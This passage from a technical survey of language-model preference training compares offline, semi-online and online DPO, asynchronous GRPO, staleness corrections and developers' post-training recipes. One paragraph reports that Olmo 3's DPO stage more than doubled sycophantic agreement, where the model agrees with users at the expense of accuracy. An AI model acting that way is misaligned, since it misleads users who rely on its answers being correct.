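| DPO, $s=100$ | – | – | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 49.8 | – | – |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 | 38.8 |

On mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update, and the differences between the refreshed runs are within the margin of error. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that mildly shuffling an online run's data does no harm. GRPO and online DPO also performed similarly, with each ahead on one of the chat benchmarks, so the choice of loss seems to matter less than whether the responses are fresh.

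The chat results are less uniform than Lanchantin and colleagues' summary suggests. Setting $s=10$ captured 95% of the gain from offline to online DPO on AlpacaEval but only 39% on Arena-Hard, where $s=5$ was needed to get close to the online score. They also found $s=100$ too unstable for chat. With 32 prompts per update, the policy sees all 1,000 prompts in about 32 updates, so at $s=100$ it would go through them about three times before the generating model changed.

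That small set of prompts probably makes offline DPO look worse than it would in ordinary use. Over 1,500 updates, each run used every prompt about 48 times, and the offline run always used responses from the starting model. Choosing the best checkpoint on separate prompts limits the damage from training too long, but it doesn't add the variety of a larger offline dataset. On mathematics, where prompts were plentiful, the gap between offline and online DPO was only 5 points on Math500.

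In the mathematics comparison, the online and semi-online runs refreshed the reference policy along with the generating model, while the offline run kept its reference fixed. Some of the 5-point difference may therefore come from the moving reference. For chat, every DPO run used the same fixed reference, learning rate and $\beta$, so only the responses differed.

Lanchantin and colleagues ran two further experiments on problems that affect offline DPO. They first added a supervised loss on the preferred response, which prevents likelihood displacement in some offline runs. It brought no benefit on mathematics, which they explain by noting that the preferred responses didn't become much less likely without it. They also tried using every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect response instead of one random pair, and saw no substantial change, so discarding the other responses apparently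 did little harm.

Refreshing the responses brings back some problems of online reinforcement learning, though. On chat, responses grew longer during training because the reward model gives longer responses higher scores. On mathematics, the policy's next-token choices became much less varied in every run that used fresh responses. The offline run may have the same problem, but the measurement used responses from the training data, which the trained policy didn't generate. A bonus for variety was hard to tune. DPO training also diverged suddenly in many runs, and Lanchantin and colleagues reduced this problem by raising a small constant in the optimiser.

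### What a longer interval saves

A semi-online run needs as many responses as an online one because each update still uses new pairs. At $s=100$, however, the generating model stays the same for 100 updates. The system can therefore generate the responses for all 6,400 prompts in one large job, with much less waiting for slow responses, as in offline sampling.

In the *EfficientRollout* measurements for Llama-3.1-8B, the system spent about three-quarters of the generation phase waiting for the last few responses. If a longer interval removed all of that waiting, generation would be four times as fast, and since generation takes 65% of each step, the whole step would be about twice as fast. This rough estimate is optimistic, and it applies to responses of up to 8,000 tokens. Lanchantin and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens or fewer, so they had less waiting to remove.

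The paper argues for the saving but doesn't measure it, since it reports no training times and no comparison at equal compute. The chat runs had the same number of updates but very different amounts of sampling. Offline DPO needs responses to 1,000 prompts once, while the refreshed runs had to cover 48,000 prompts, counting repeats. The results therefore show that rare refreshes can be enough, but not whether an offline run with the same compute and many more prompts would have caught up.

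### Why each round makes the next one easier

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why refreshing works. After one round, the policy is closer to the target, so its responses cover the target better. The next batch is then more informative, which brings the policy closer still.

Their definition of coverage differs from the probability ratio that Song and colleagues used. They describe each response by a list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$ and consider policies of the form

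$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

where the target $\pi^*$, the optimum of the RLHF objective, has parameters $\theta^*$. A policy covers the target well if its responses vary in all the ways that the target's responses do. If $\mathbb V(\pi)$ is the average covariance of the features for a given prompt, the coverage constant is the smallest $C$ for which

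$$\mathbb V(\pi^*)\preceq C\cdot\mathbb V(\pi)$$

This means that in any direction, the target's variance is at most $C$ times the policy's. A lower constant is better. Let $C(r)$ be the largest constant among policies whose parameters are within a distance $r$ of the target's. It is at most $e^{2r}$, and it equals 1 when $r = 0$, where the policy matches the target.

If the policy starts a round at a distance of at most $r_k$ and trains on $n$ new pairs, then with high probability the distance afterwards is at most $r_{k+1}$, where

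$$r_{k+1}^2\;=\;c\,\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

and $c$ collects the number of features, the range of the rewards and some logarithms. To see what this does, take $c=1$, $C(r)=e^{2r}$ and 1,000 pairs per round, starting at a distance of 3:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 403 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 3.6 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 1.1 | 0.034 |

If all 3,000 pairs came from the starting policy, the constant would remain 403 and the distance would be 0.37. Reaching 0.034 that way would take about 358,000 pairs.

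Rounds help only if the batches are large enough. With 40 pairs per round, the formula gives a distance of 3.2 after the first round, up from 3. The theorem requires $n$ to be at least of the order of $C(R)$, where $R$ is the policy's largest possible starting distance. Above that threshold, the distance shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor of order $R/\sqrt n$.

To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, the two approaches then need roughly the following numbers of pairs, ignoring constants and some logarithms:

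$$\text{offline: } \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{in rounds: } \max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation, referring to the factor that multiplies $C(R)$, which is $1/\varepsilon^2$ offline and a logarithm when training in rounds. Both approaches still need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ pairs for high precision, but training in rounds avoids multiplying that number by the poor coverage of the starting policy.

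The offline rate is a worst case, proved using a starting policy built to be difficult, so offline DPO may do much better on a real dataset. Refreshing the responses in rounds doesn't solve the problem for a policy that almost never writes good responses, because the first batch still has to be of order $C(R)$. The theorem also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a policy that can represent the target, and labels that follow people's true preferences. If a reward model supplies the labels, the policy converges to the preferences that model predicts, including its mistakes.

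Under a slightly stronger assumption about how fast coverage worsens with distance, the best schedule uses large batches at the beginning and end and smaller ones in between, because the early batches must overcome poor coverage and the last one determines the final precision. Kim and colleagues also design a sampler that draws half of each batch from a fixed, specially chosen distribution. In theory, this sampler needs only two rounds and does not depend on the starting policy's coverage, but it requires a known set of features and a separate calculation for every prompt.

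Their experiments with language models are simpler. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model as judge. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. Three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%. The 4-point advantage over offline DPO is much smaller than the 30 points in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment, though the experiments differ in the number of refreshes, the prompts and the strength of the penalty. On summaries of Reddit posts, the model trained online kept improving over five rounds, while the one trained with offline DPO stopped improving early and then got worse.

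### Whether to refresh the reference policy as well

After a round, the developer can measure the next round's KL penalty from either the original reference policy or the updated policy. The theorem uses the original. Kim and colleagues warn that using the updated policy compounds the effect of the reward, because each round then tilts a policy that earlier rounds have already tilted.

For the two wine-stain answers, with a reward difference of 1 and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of 0.881. If that policy becomes the reference for a second round, the probability rises to 0.982, and after a third round it is 0.998. Three such rounds have the same optimum as one round with a third of the original $\beta$. With enough rounds, the policy gives only the highest-scoring response, even if its reward is only slightly higher.

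Experiments with REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward and updates its reference every round, gave a hint of this. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose to 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a corrected version kept rising, to 44.1%. These differences are small, and a difference of one point means little on this benchmark.

Lanchantin and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics. When they kept the reference fixed in online DPO, responses could collapse to very short ones and the reward fell. They suggest that the starting model's short answers were more often correct and that training overgeneralised from this. Training was stable when they updated the reference. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on correct mathematics answers is also less of a concern than one that puts it on the chat response a reward model scores highest. For chat, they kept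 the reference fixed.

### How developers divide the work

Most published recipes combine these methods. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change from InstructGPT's single pipeline to the open recipes of 2024. Llama 3 used no online reinforcement learning. According to the survey, it was trained in six rounds, each combining rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and the best models then generated the next round's responses. Tülu 3 replaced the rounds with one DPO stage, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

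Later developers have disagreed about the order. The table draws on the technical reports *Olmo 3* (2025), *Ministral 3* (2026) and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), and on Meta's announcement of Llama 4, as quoted in a page of notes titled *llama 4*.

| Model | Stages after pre-training |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | six rounds of reward modelling, rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
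| Tülu 3 (2024) | supervised fine-tuning, DPO, verifiable rewards |
| Llama 4 (2025) | light supervised fine-tuning, online reinforcement learning, light DPO |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | supervised fine-tuning, offline DPO, verifiable rewards |
| Ministral 3 Instruct (2026) | supervised fine-tuning, online DPO |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning (2026) | supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, online DPO |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | supervised fine-tuning, verifiable rewards |
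| Apertus 1.5, 70B (2026) | supervised fine-tuning, verifiable rewards, DPO on offline and online pairs |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B (2026) | supervised fine-tuning, verifiable rewards, online DPO, self-distillation guided by a published charter |

The case for running offline DPO before reinforcement learning is that stored responses can teach a model things it would rarely do by itself, as Zhao and colleagues point out, whereas on-policy training improves what the model already does. The clearest ablation is from Olmo 3, whose developers ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, starting from either the supervised model or the DPO model. Starting from the DPO model gave better results overall, although the supervised model nearly caught up on some tests that the training targeted, such as competition mathematics.

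The pairs behind this result came from other models. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's DPO data include 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Olmo 3's developers found that the contrast between the two responses was essential, because further supervised training on the preferred responses alone made the model worse on every evaluation. Their finding is unexpected given Tang and colleagues' experiments, which suggest that responses so unlike the policy's own should help little.

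An offline stage can also leave faults that the later online stage doesn't remove. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) more than doubled after DPO, and the problem persisted through later reinforcement learning. Preference pairs judged by GPT caused less sycophancy than pairs from a large and a small Qwen model. Rewards for correct mathematics or code wouldn't necessarily penalise sycophancy, so sampling fresh responses isn't enough on its own to prevent it.

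Meta put DPO last in Llama 4, arguing that supervised fine-tuning and DPO can "over-constrain the model". BestHub's *Inside Llama 4*, a secondary account, says that the final DPO stage dealt with poor responses in edge cases. Olmo 3's ablation shows that DPO before reinforcement learning is better than no DPO, but it doesn't test DPO afterwards, so it doesn't show that Meta's order is worse.

### Online DPO as the last stage

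Several of the 2026 recipes finish with online DPO, mainly to correct problems that appear only when the model generates its own text. For Ministral 3, Mistral's developers sample two responses to each prompt and use a reward model to estimate the probability that each is better. They use this probability as a soft label, much as Zhang and colleagues did with DP3O. A response that gets stuck in an endless loop loses automatically. The model can also run tools while it generates, which improved its tool use. The developers report that online DPO matched people's preferences significantly better than offline DPO.

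If an offline dataset contains no responses that loop endlessly, it can't teach the policy to avoid them. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles both images and text, gives the same reason for an online DPO stage. After this stage, 3.8% of responses still ran on without end, fewer than at earlier checkpoints. The developers stopped the stage early, when the scores levelled off, and report that the model kept its reasoning ability.

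Stopping early may be important because a final preference stage can erase the effects of earlier training. Lanchantin and colleagues tried both orders with online DPO. GPT-4o assigned the chat scores below, so the AlpacaEval figures aren't comparable with those in the earlier table.

| First stage | Second stage | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics | none | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
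| chat | none | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| chat | mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| mathematics | chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| both together | none | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat after mathematics lowered accuracy on Math500 from 58.7% to 33.3%, below the starting model's 47.4%. In the reverse order, the model kept most of both gains, and mixing the two kinds of prompt in each batch also worked. The damage in the fourth row isn't inevitable, since that chat stage used a weak KL penalty and a reward model that doesn't check whether answers are correct, whereas Llama 4's final DPO stage was deliberately light. But a developer who puts preference training last should measure reasoning again afterwards, or keep some problems with checkable answers in the training data.

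Mellum 2 has no preference stage, so the question doesn't arise. Every prompt in its reinforcement-learning data has an answer that a program can check, because its developers didn't want noise from a learned reward model to dominate the updates. A general assistant can't skip that stage, since no program can check which answer about a wine stain people would prefer.

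## Training on samples from an older version of the model

When a model trains in rounds, the GPUs that update it still have to wait for each new set of responses. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by generating responses and updating the policy at the same time, so each update uses responses from an older policy. For short responses, a lag of one or two updates does little harm. At longer lags, standard GRPO can collapse, but changes to the learning rate or the loss can keep training stable with responses that are dozens or hundreds of updates old.

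### Generating and training at the same time

An asynchronous system divides its GPUs into two groups. One group generates responses continuously, while the other trains on the finished responses and periodically sends back new weights. In the simplest version, the first group generates the next batch while the second trains on the previous one, so the responses come from a model one update old.

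Dividing the GPUs between generation and training saves time by reducing how long they sit idle. The division alone doesn't make a step faster. Suppose that ten GPUs take 60 seconds to generate a batch and then 40 seconds to train on it. If both jobs scaled perfectly, six GPUs would need 100 seconds to generate a batch and the other four would need 100 seconds to train on one, so a step would still take 100 seconds. In the *EfficientRollout* measurements, most of the generation phase was spent waiting for the last few responses, and an asynchronous system can use that time to start on new prompts.

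The lag can differ between responses and even within one. Some systems load new weights while a response is still being generated, so different policies produce its beginning and end. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits the lag into what builds up during generation and what builds up while the finished response waits for the trainer. If version 10 of the policy generates the first half of a response and version 12 the second half, the average lag on completion is one update. If the trainer then uses the response at version 15, waiting adds three more.

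When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, allowing a longer lag slowed early learning, most noticeably with a limit of eight updates. Discarding the oldest responses would remove mostly long ones, creating the same bias towards short answers as in the *SortedRL* trial. Their method, PACE, discards responses only when more are waiting than the trainer needs. It also counts a long generation time less heavily against a response if the policy's probabilities for the text have hardly changed. They report that PACE matched synchronous training with 47% less GPU time.

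GRPO adds another delay because it can't compute advantages until every response in a group is complete. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the finished responses grow staler in the meantime.

Generation and training can overlap without using stale responses. A trainer can compute gradients for finished responses while others are still being generated, as long as it changes the weights only after the whole batch. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that runs both at once and remains strictly on-policy. But if every update needs a complete batch from the current policy, the slowest response can still delay it.

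### The first study of asynchronous RLHF

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, tested how far training samples can lag behind the model before performance drops. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with a learned reward model, and used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. With a lag of one update, online DPO matched the synchronous run's win rate and KL divergence at all three model sizes. At 2.8 billion parameters, the asynchronous run finished 25% faster. They also report training an 8-billion-parameter chatbot about 40% faster and a small mathematics model about 70% faster, with no loss of quality.

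These speed-ups don't come from asynchrony alone. In the summarisation runs, the synchronous system generated responses with a general training library, while the asynchronous one used vLLM, a dedicated inference program. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, vLLM was 12 times as fast. Using vLLM in the synchronous system too would probably have narrowed the gap, although switching between the two programs on the same GPUs takes time and memory.

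To measure the effect of staleness separately, Noukhovitch and colleagues had the policy generate $N$ batches at once, then made $N$ updates before generating more. With $N=64$, the last update used responses that were 63 updates old. PPO's win rate was similar for $N=1$ and $N=2$ but fell as $N$ increased further. At a given KL divergence, the win rate was about the same for every $N$. Stale responses therefore seem to have slowed PPO down without worsening the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model.

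PPO did best with fresh responses, but online DPO degraded much less with stale ones and was the only method that learned a reasonable amount at $N=64$. RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method that uses the other sampled responses as its baseline, also deteriorated. DPO likely held up better in part because its loss, unlike a plain policy gradient, doesn't require samples from the current policy. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the contrast between a better and a worse response matters, because supervised training on the better of two samples did not hold up either. Lanchantin and colleagues' results with semi-online DPO also suggest that DPO works well with stale responses.

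Larger policies were less sensitive to staleness, but a larger reward model didn't help. When generation was the bottleneck, taking two or three updates on each batch gave the smaller policies a higher win rate from the same number of responses. But Noukhovitch and colleagues found that such ways of using idle GPUs reduced performance in other respects.

### Reweighting old responses

In principle, reweighting can correct for staleness exactly. Let $\mu$ be the older policy that generated the responses. The policy gradient is an average over the current policy $\pi_\theta$, but we can rewrite it as an average over $\mu$:

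$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose the old policy gave each of the two wine-stain answers half the time, and the current policy gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%. The importance ratio $w$ is then 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If the old policy wrote five copies of each answer, the weighted samples count as eight copies of A and two of B, which is the mix expected from the current policy.

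The correction is exact on average if the old policy could have written every response that the current one can, and if the advantage doesn't depend on the old policy. In GRPO it does, because the advantage compares each response with others from the same old policy. The larger problem is that the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

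If every token in a 500-token response is just 1% more likely than before, the product is $1.01^{500}\approx 145$. For 1,000 tokens it is about 21,000. A few responses with such large weights can dominate an update. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted responses would give an equally reliable average. For a batch of $B$ responses, it is

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_{i=1}^{B}w_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{B}w_i^2}$$

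If one response in a batch of eight has a weight of 145 and the others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is $152^2/(145^2+7)\approx 1.1$, so the model learns almost entirely from that one response.

In practice, some tokens become more likely and others less, but the product of the token ratios, $w$, still becomes unstable as responses get longer. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that a typical ratio lies between 0.95 and 1.05. If the logarithm of $w$ is roughly normal, the effective sample size in a very large batch is about 29% of the batch for 500-token responses and 0.7% for 2,000-token responses. Exact reweighting is therefore much more practical for short summaries than for long reasoning traces.

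### Token ratios and clipping

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token by its own ratio. In the 500-token example, each token has a weight of 1.01 instead of 145, so the variance is far lower. But each weight corrects only for the choice of that token, not for the text before it.

For example, suppose the old policy opened half of its answers with "Tannins", and the current policy does so only 5% of the time. If nothing else has changed, the exact correction gives every token in those answers a weight of 0.1. Token ratios give that weight only to the opening word and leave the rest at 1. Half of the training on later tokens then goes to answers with an opening that the current policy rarely uses.

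Clipping reduces the variance further, because a token stops contributing once its ratio has moved too far in the direction its advantage pushes it. However, a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 5 still contributes at five times the normal weight. Clipping also has no effect on the first update after the policies match, when every ratio is 1. If that update is too large, clipped tokens provide no gradient to bring the policy back.

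Another approach caps the ratio of the whole response. With a cap of 8, the weight of 145 becomes 8, which raises the effective sample size from 1.1 to 3.2. But the cap biases the update, because that response should have a weight of 145. Masking is more drastic because it removes any response whose ratio is too large.

He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, express the trade-off as a bound on how quickly training converges. The bound increases with both the average squared size of the gradient estimate and its squared bias. When a cap limits the estimate's size no matter how stale the samples are, staleness affects the bound only through the bias that the cap introduces.

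They therefore propose capping the average ratio of a group instead of each response's ratio. Suppose four responses have ratios of 1.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, which average 1. An individual cap of 1.2 would reduce the first ratio, even though the group needs no adjustment. A group cap of 1.2 applies only when the average exceeds 1.2, and then it scales down all four ratios by the same factor. In theory, the bias from the group cap disappears as groups become larger, while the bias from clipping individual responses can remain.

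But capping the average ratio doesn't help when one response dominates its group. In the earlier example, the average ratio is 19, so a cap of 1.2 shrinks the group's update about 16-fold, but the effective sample size is still 1.1. The proof also doesn't cover systems that select responses by completion time.

### When GRPO collapses

Staleness is measured in updates, but how much each update changes the policy depends on the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied staleness and the learning rate together. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using 256 prompts per update and eight responses to each prompt. The generator received new weights every $S$ updates. They used ordinary GRPO with clipping and a weak KL penalty, but no further correction for staleness.

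Song and colleagues define collapse as a sudden, severe drop in the average training reward. The table gives the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models.

| Learning rate | $S=8$ | $S=16$ | $S=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the interval multiplied by the learning rate, $S\eta$. Every run with $S\eta \le 1.6\times10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run with $S\eta \ge 3.2\times10^{-6}$ collapsed. The largest stable learning rate is therefore roughly proportional to $1/S$. This is plausible because the optimiser normalises the size of each step, so $S\eta$ limits how far the policy can move from the generator before the next synchronisation.

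The runs that collapsed all did so when the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate reached $3.2\times10^{-5}$, so lowering the learning rate can delay a collapse without preventing it. With $S=32$ and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, a 300-update trial would have looked successful, but the run collapsed after 320. At $8\times10^{-8}$, the 3-billion-parameter model was still stable after about 1,400 updates, more than three times as long as an unstable run would last under this rule. There seems to be a real threshold for collapse, at least over that length of training.

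The reward can rise until shortly before the collapse, so a rising reward isn't evidence that training is safe. Song and colleagues also measured how similar each gradient's direction was to that of the previous one. Near the threshold, this similarity rose only just before the collapse, too late to give much warning.

These laws are less precise than the exact agreement in the table suggests. The policy that generates the responses changes only every $S$ updates, so Song and colleagues could observe a collapse only at those points. With $S=32$ and the highest learning rate, the first refreshed policy had already collapsed, but the collapse could have happened at any time in the first 32 updates. They ran most settings only once, although three runs of the larger model at $S=32$ agreed at every learning rate.

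In another test at $S=16$, Qwen3-8B collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three higher learning rates and was stable at the lowest. The product of updates and learning rate was again constant, but twice as large as for the Llama models, so developers have to find the limits for each set-up. Song and colleagues' explanation assumes that stale gradients reinforce the policy's recent movement, but they did not measure this directly.

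A team that wants to double the synchronisation interval could reasonably halve the learning rate as a first guess, then test that setting for as long as the real run will last. But the policy may need more updates at a lower learning rate, so synchronising less often doesn't necessarily shorten training.

### Adjusting the learning rate to the effective sample size

VCPO (variance controlled policy optimisation) uses the effective sample size to decide how large each update should be. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Stable Asynchrony* after examining why asynchronous runs collapse. In one example, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a lag of up to ten updates. The effective sample size fell first. Then the KL divergence between the generator and the trained policy surged, and reward and accuracy dropped sharply.

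VCPO starts with ratios for whole responses, capped at 8. It then adjusts the learning rate:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{off}}}{\rho_{\text{on}}}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\text{ESS}}{B}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{off}}$ is the current batch's effective sample size divided by its actual size, calculated from the ratios before capping. The constant $\rho_{\text{on}}$ is the same fraction for an on-policy step, which can be below 1 because of the mismatch between the training and inference programs. The square root comes from a common rule for Adam-family optimisers that a batch four times as large allows twice the learning rate. For the batch of eight with an effective size of 1.1, the learning rate falls to about 37% of its normal value if $\rho_{\text{on}}=1$.

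VCPO also replaces GRPO's average-reward baseline with the one that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient:

$$b^*=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2\,R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2}$$

where $R_i$ is a response's reward and $g_i$ is the gradient of its log-probability. Suppose that a correct response has a weight of 8 and a wrong one has a weight of 1, with gradients of equal size. The average reward is 0.5, so with an ordinary baseline the correct response contributes $8\times0.5=4$ and the wrong one −0.5. The new baseline is $64/65\approx0.985$, which changes these contributions to 0.12 and −0.985, so the heavily weighted response no longer dominates.

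A fixed baseline doesn't change the expected update when the ratios are exact, but it can when they are capped, so this method also lowers variance while introducing some bias. In Huang and colleagues' test, calculating the baseline added 19% to the time per step and 14% to memory use.

The table compares VCPO with synchronous training. Countdown is a set of arithmetic puzzles, and AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition where the model could use tools.

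| Test | Lag | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

VCPO was about 1.6 times as fast as synchronous training on Countdown, 1.4 times on MATH-500 and 2.5 times on the task with tools. Part of the last speedup came from using fewer updates, 220 instead of 300. Per update, VCPO was about 1.8 times as fast on that task. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 1.1-point difference in accuracy means little.

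In the tool-use runs, where responses could be up to 12,000 tokens long with up to five tool calls, training with capped ratios alone collapsed at a lag of only two updates. In a separate stress test, VCPO remained stable at a lag of 128 updates, but increasing the lag beyond about ten saved no more time. Huang and colleagues tested only dense models with up to 7 billion parameters. They note that the mismatch between generator and trainer may be a bigger problem for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

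### Replacing the policy gradient

Instead of correcting the policy gradient, a developer can use a loss that doesn't need samples from the current policy. OAPL, which Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, does this with the same closed-form solution that DPO uses. But its KL penalty keeps the policy close to the lagged policy $\mu$ that generated the responses, not to the original reference policy. The optimum then satisfies

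$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-V^*(x),\qquad V^*(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The term $V^*$ is the $\beta\log Z$ that cancels in DPO's derivation. OAPL instead estimates it from a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt:

$$\hat V(x)=\beta\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_i)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Training then minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the first equation:

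$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OAPL}}=\sum_x\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y_i)-\hat V(x)\big)\Big)^2$$

Suppose one of four responses is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the other three get 0. With $\beta=1$, the estimate $\hat V$ is 0.357. The target log-ratios are 0.643 for the correct response and −0.357 for the others, so the correct response should become 1.9 times as likely and each wrong one 0.7 times as likely.

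If $\hat V$ is accurate, the optimal policy minimises this loss whichever policy generated the responses. The importance ratio now appears only inside a logarithm, so a ratio of 145 enters as about 5. Up to a constant factor, each response moves the policy in the direction

$$\Big(r-\hat V-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

Just after synchronisation, the log-ratio is zero, so the update is an ordinary policy gradient with $\hat V$ as its baseline. As the policy moves away from $\mu$, the last term pulls it back more strongly. At each synchronisation, the generator receives the new weights and the system deletes the old responses so that $\hat V$ always comes from a single policy.

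The experiments depart from this derivation by using a much smaller $\beta$ in the loss than in the estimate of $\hat V$. Ritter and colleagues tried 1 and 5 for the estimate, and 0.01 and 0.001 for the loss. With values of 1 and 0.01, the target log-ratio for the correct response in the example is 64 instead of 0.643. No policy can reach that target for all correct responses when a quarter of the old policy's responses are already correct. In practice, the loss is therefore closer to a policy gradient with a mild pull towards the old policy than to a regression that reaches its target.

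On competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Thinking reached higher accuracy on all three benchmarks when trained with OAPL, synchronising every 50 updates, than with GRPO at a lag of at most one update. This held both for a single attempt and when a problem counted as solved if any of five or ten attempts succeeded. The OAPL-trained model's output also remained more varied. These figures use each run's highest test accuracy, which makes both methods look better than they are. OAPL training was still stable with synchronisation only every 100 updates.

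With an interval of 50 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, $S\eta$ is $5\times10^{-5}$, about 16 times the smallest value at which GRPO collapsed in Song and colleagues' Llama tests. OAPL therefore appears to tolerate much more staleness than GRPO, though the factor of 16 is only a rough guide because the models and batches differ.

The coding experiment was almost entirely offline. Ritter and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from a 14-billion-parameter model, removed prompts with no correct response, and trained the model for about 400 updates. They then generated one new dataset and trained on it for four passes. The best checkpoint matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same base with a version of GRPO.

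OAPL used about 200,000 responses, while DeepCoder used about 650,000, or 580,000 if its shorter responses count as half. But the two also used different prompts and training recipes. Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce the 60.6% accuracy that DeepCoder's developers reported, and compared OAPL with the lower score they measured themselves.

### Four other corrections

Other methods keep some form of the importance ratio but limit its influence. The table summarises four of them, based on descriptions by Ritter, Huang, He and their colleagues.

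| Method | Treatment of importance ratios | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| TOPR | bounds the gradients of tokens with large ratios | part of the exact correction for those tokens |
| CISPO | caps each token's ratio but keeps its gradient | the correction for earlier text, and the full weight of large ratios |
| GSPO | uses the geometric mean of the token ratios in a response, then clips by response | the true size of the change in a long response's probability |
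| M2PO | drops tokens until an estimate of the average squared ratio is below a limit | whatever the dropped tokens could have taught |

If each of a response's 500 tokens becomes 1% more likely, GSPO's ratio is 1.01 instead of 145. This keeps the variance low, but the ratio may stay close to 1 even when a long response has become far more or less likely. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GSPO didn't reliably prevent collapse at a lag of up to 12 updates, although its developers hadn't designed it for such stale data. No experiment here compares all four methods with the same model, data and lag, so we can't rank them.

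### What carries over to learned rewards

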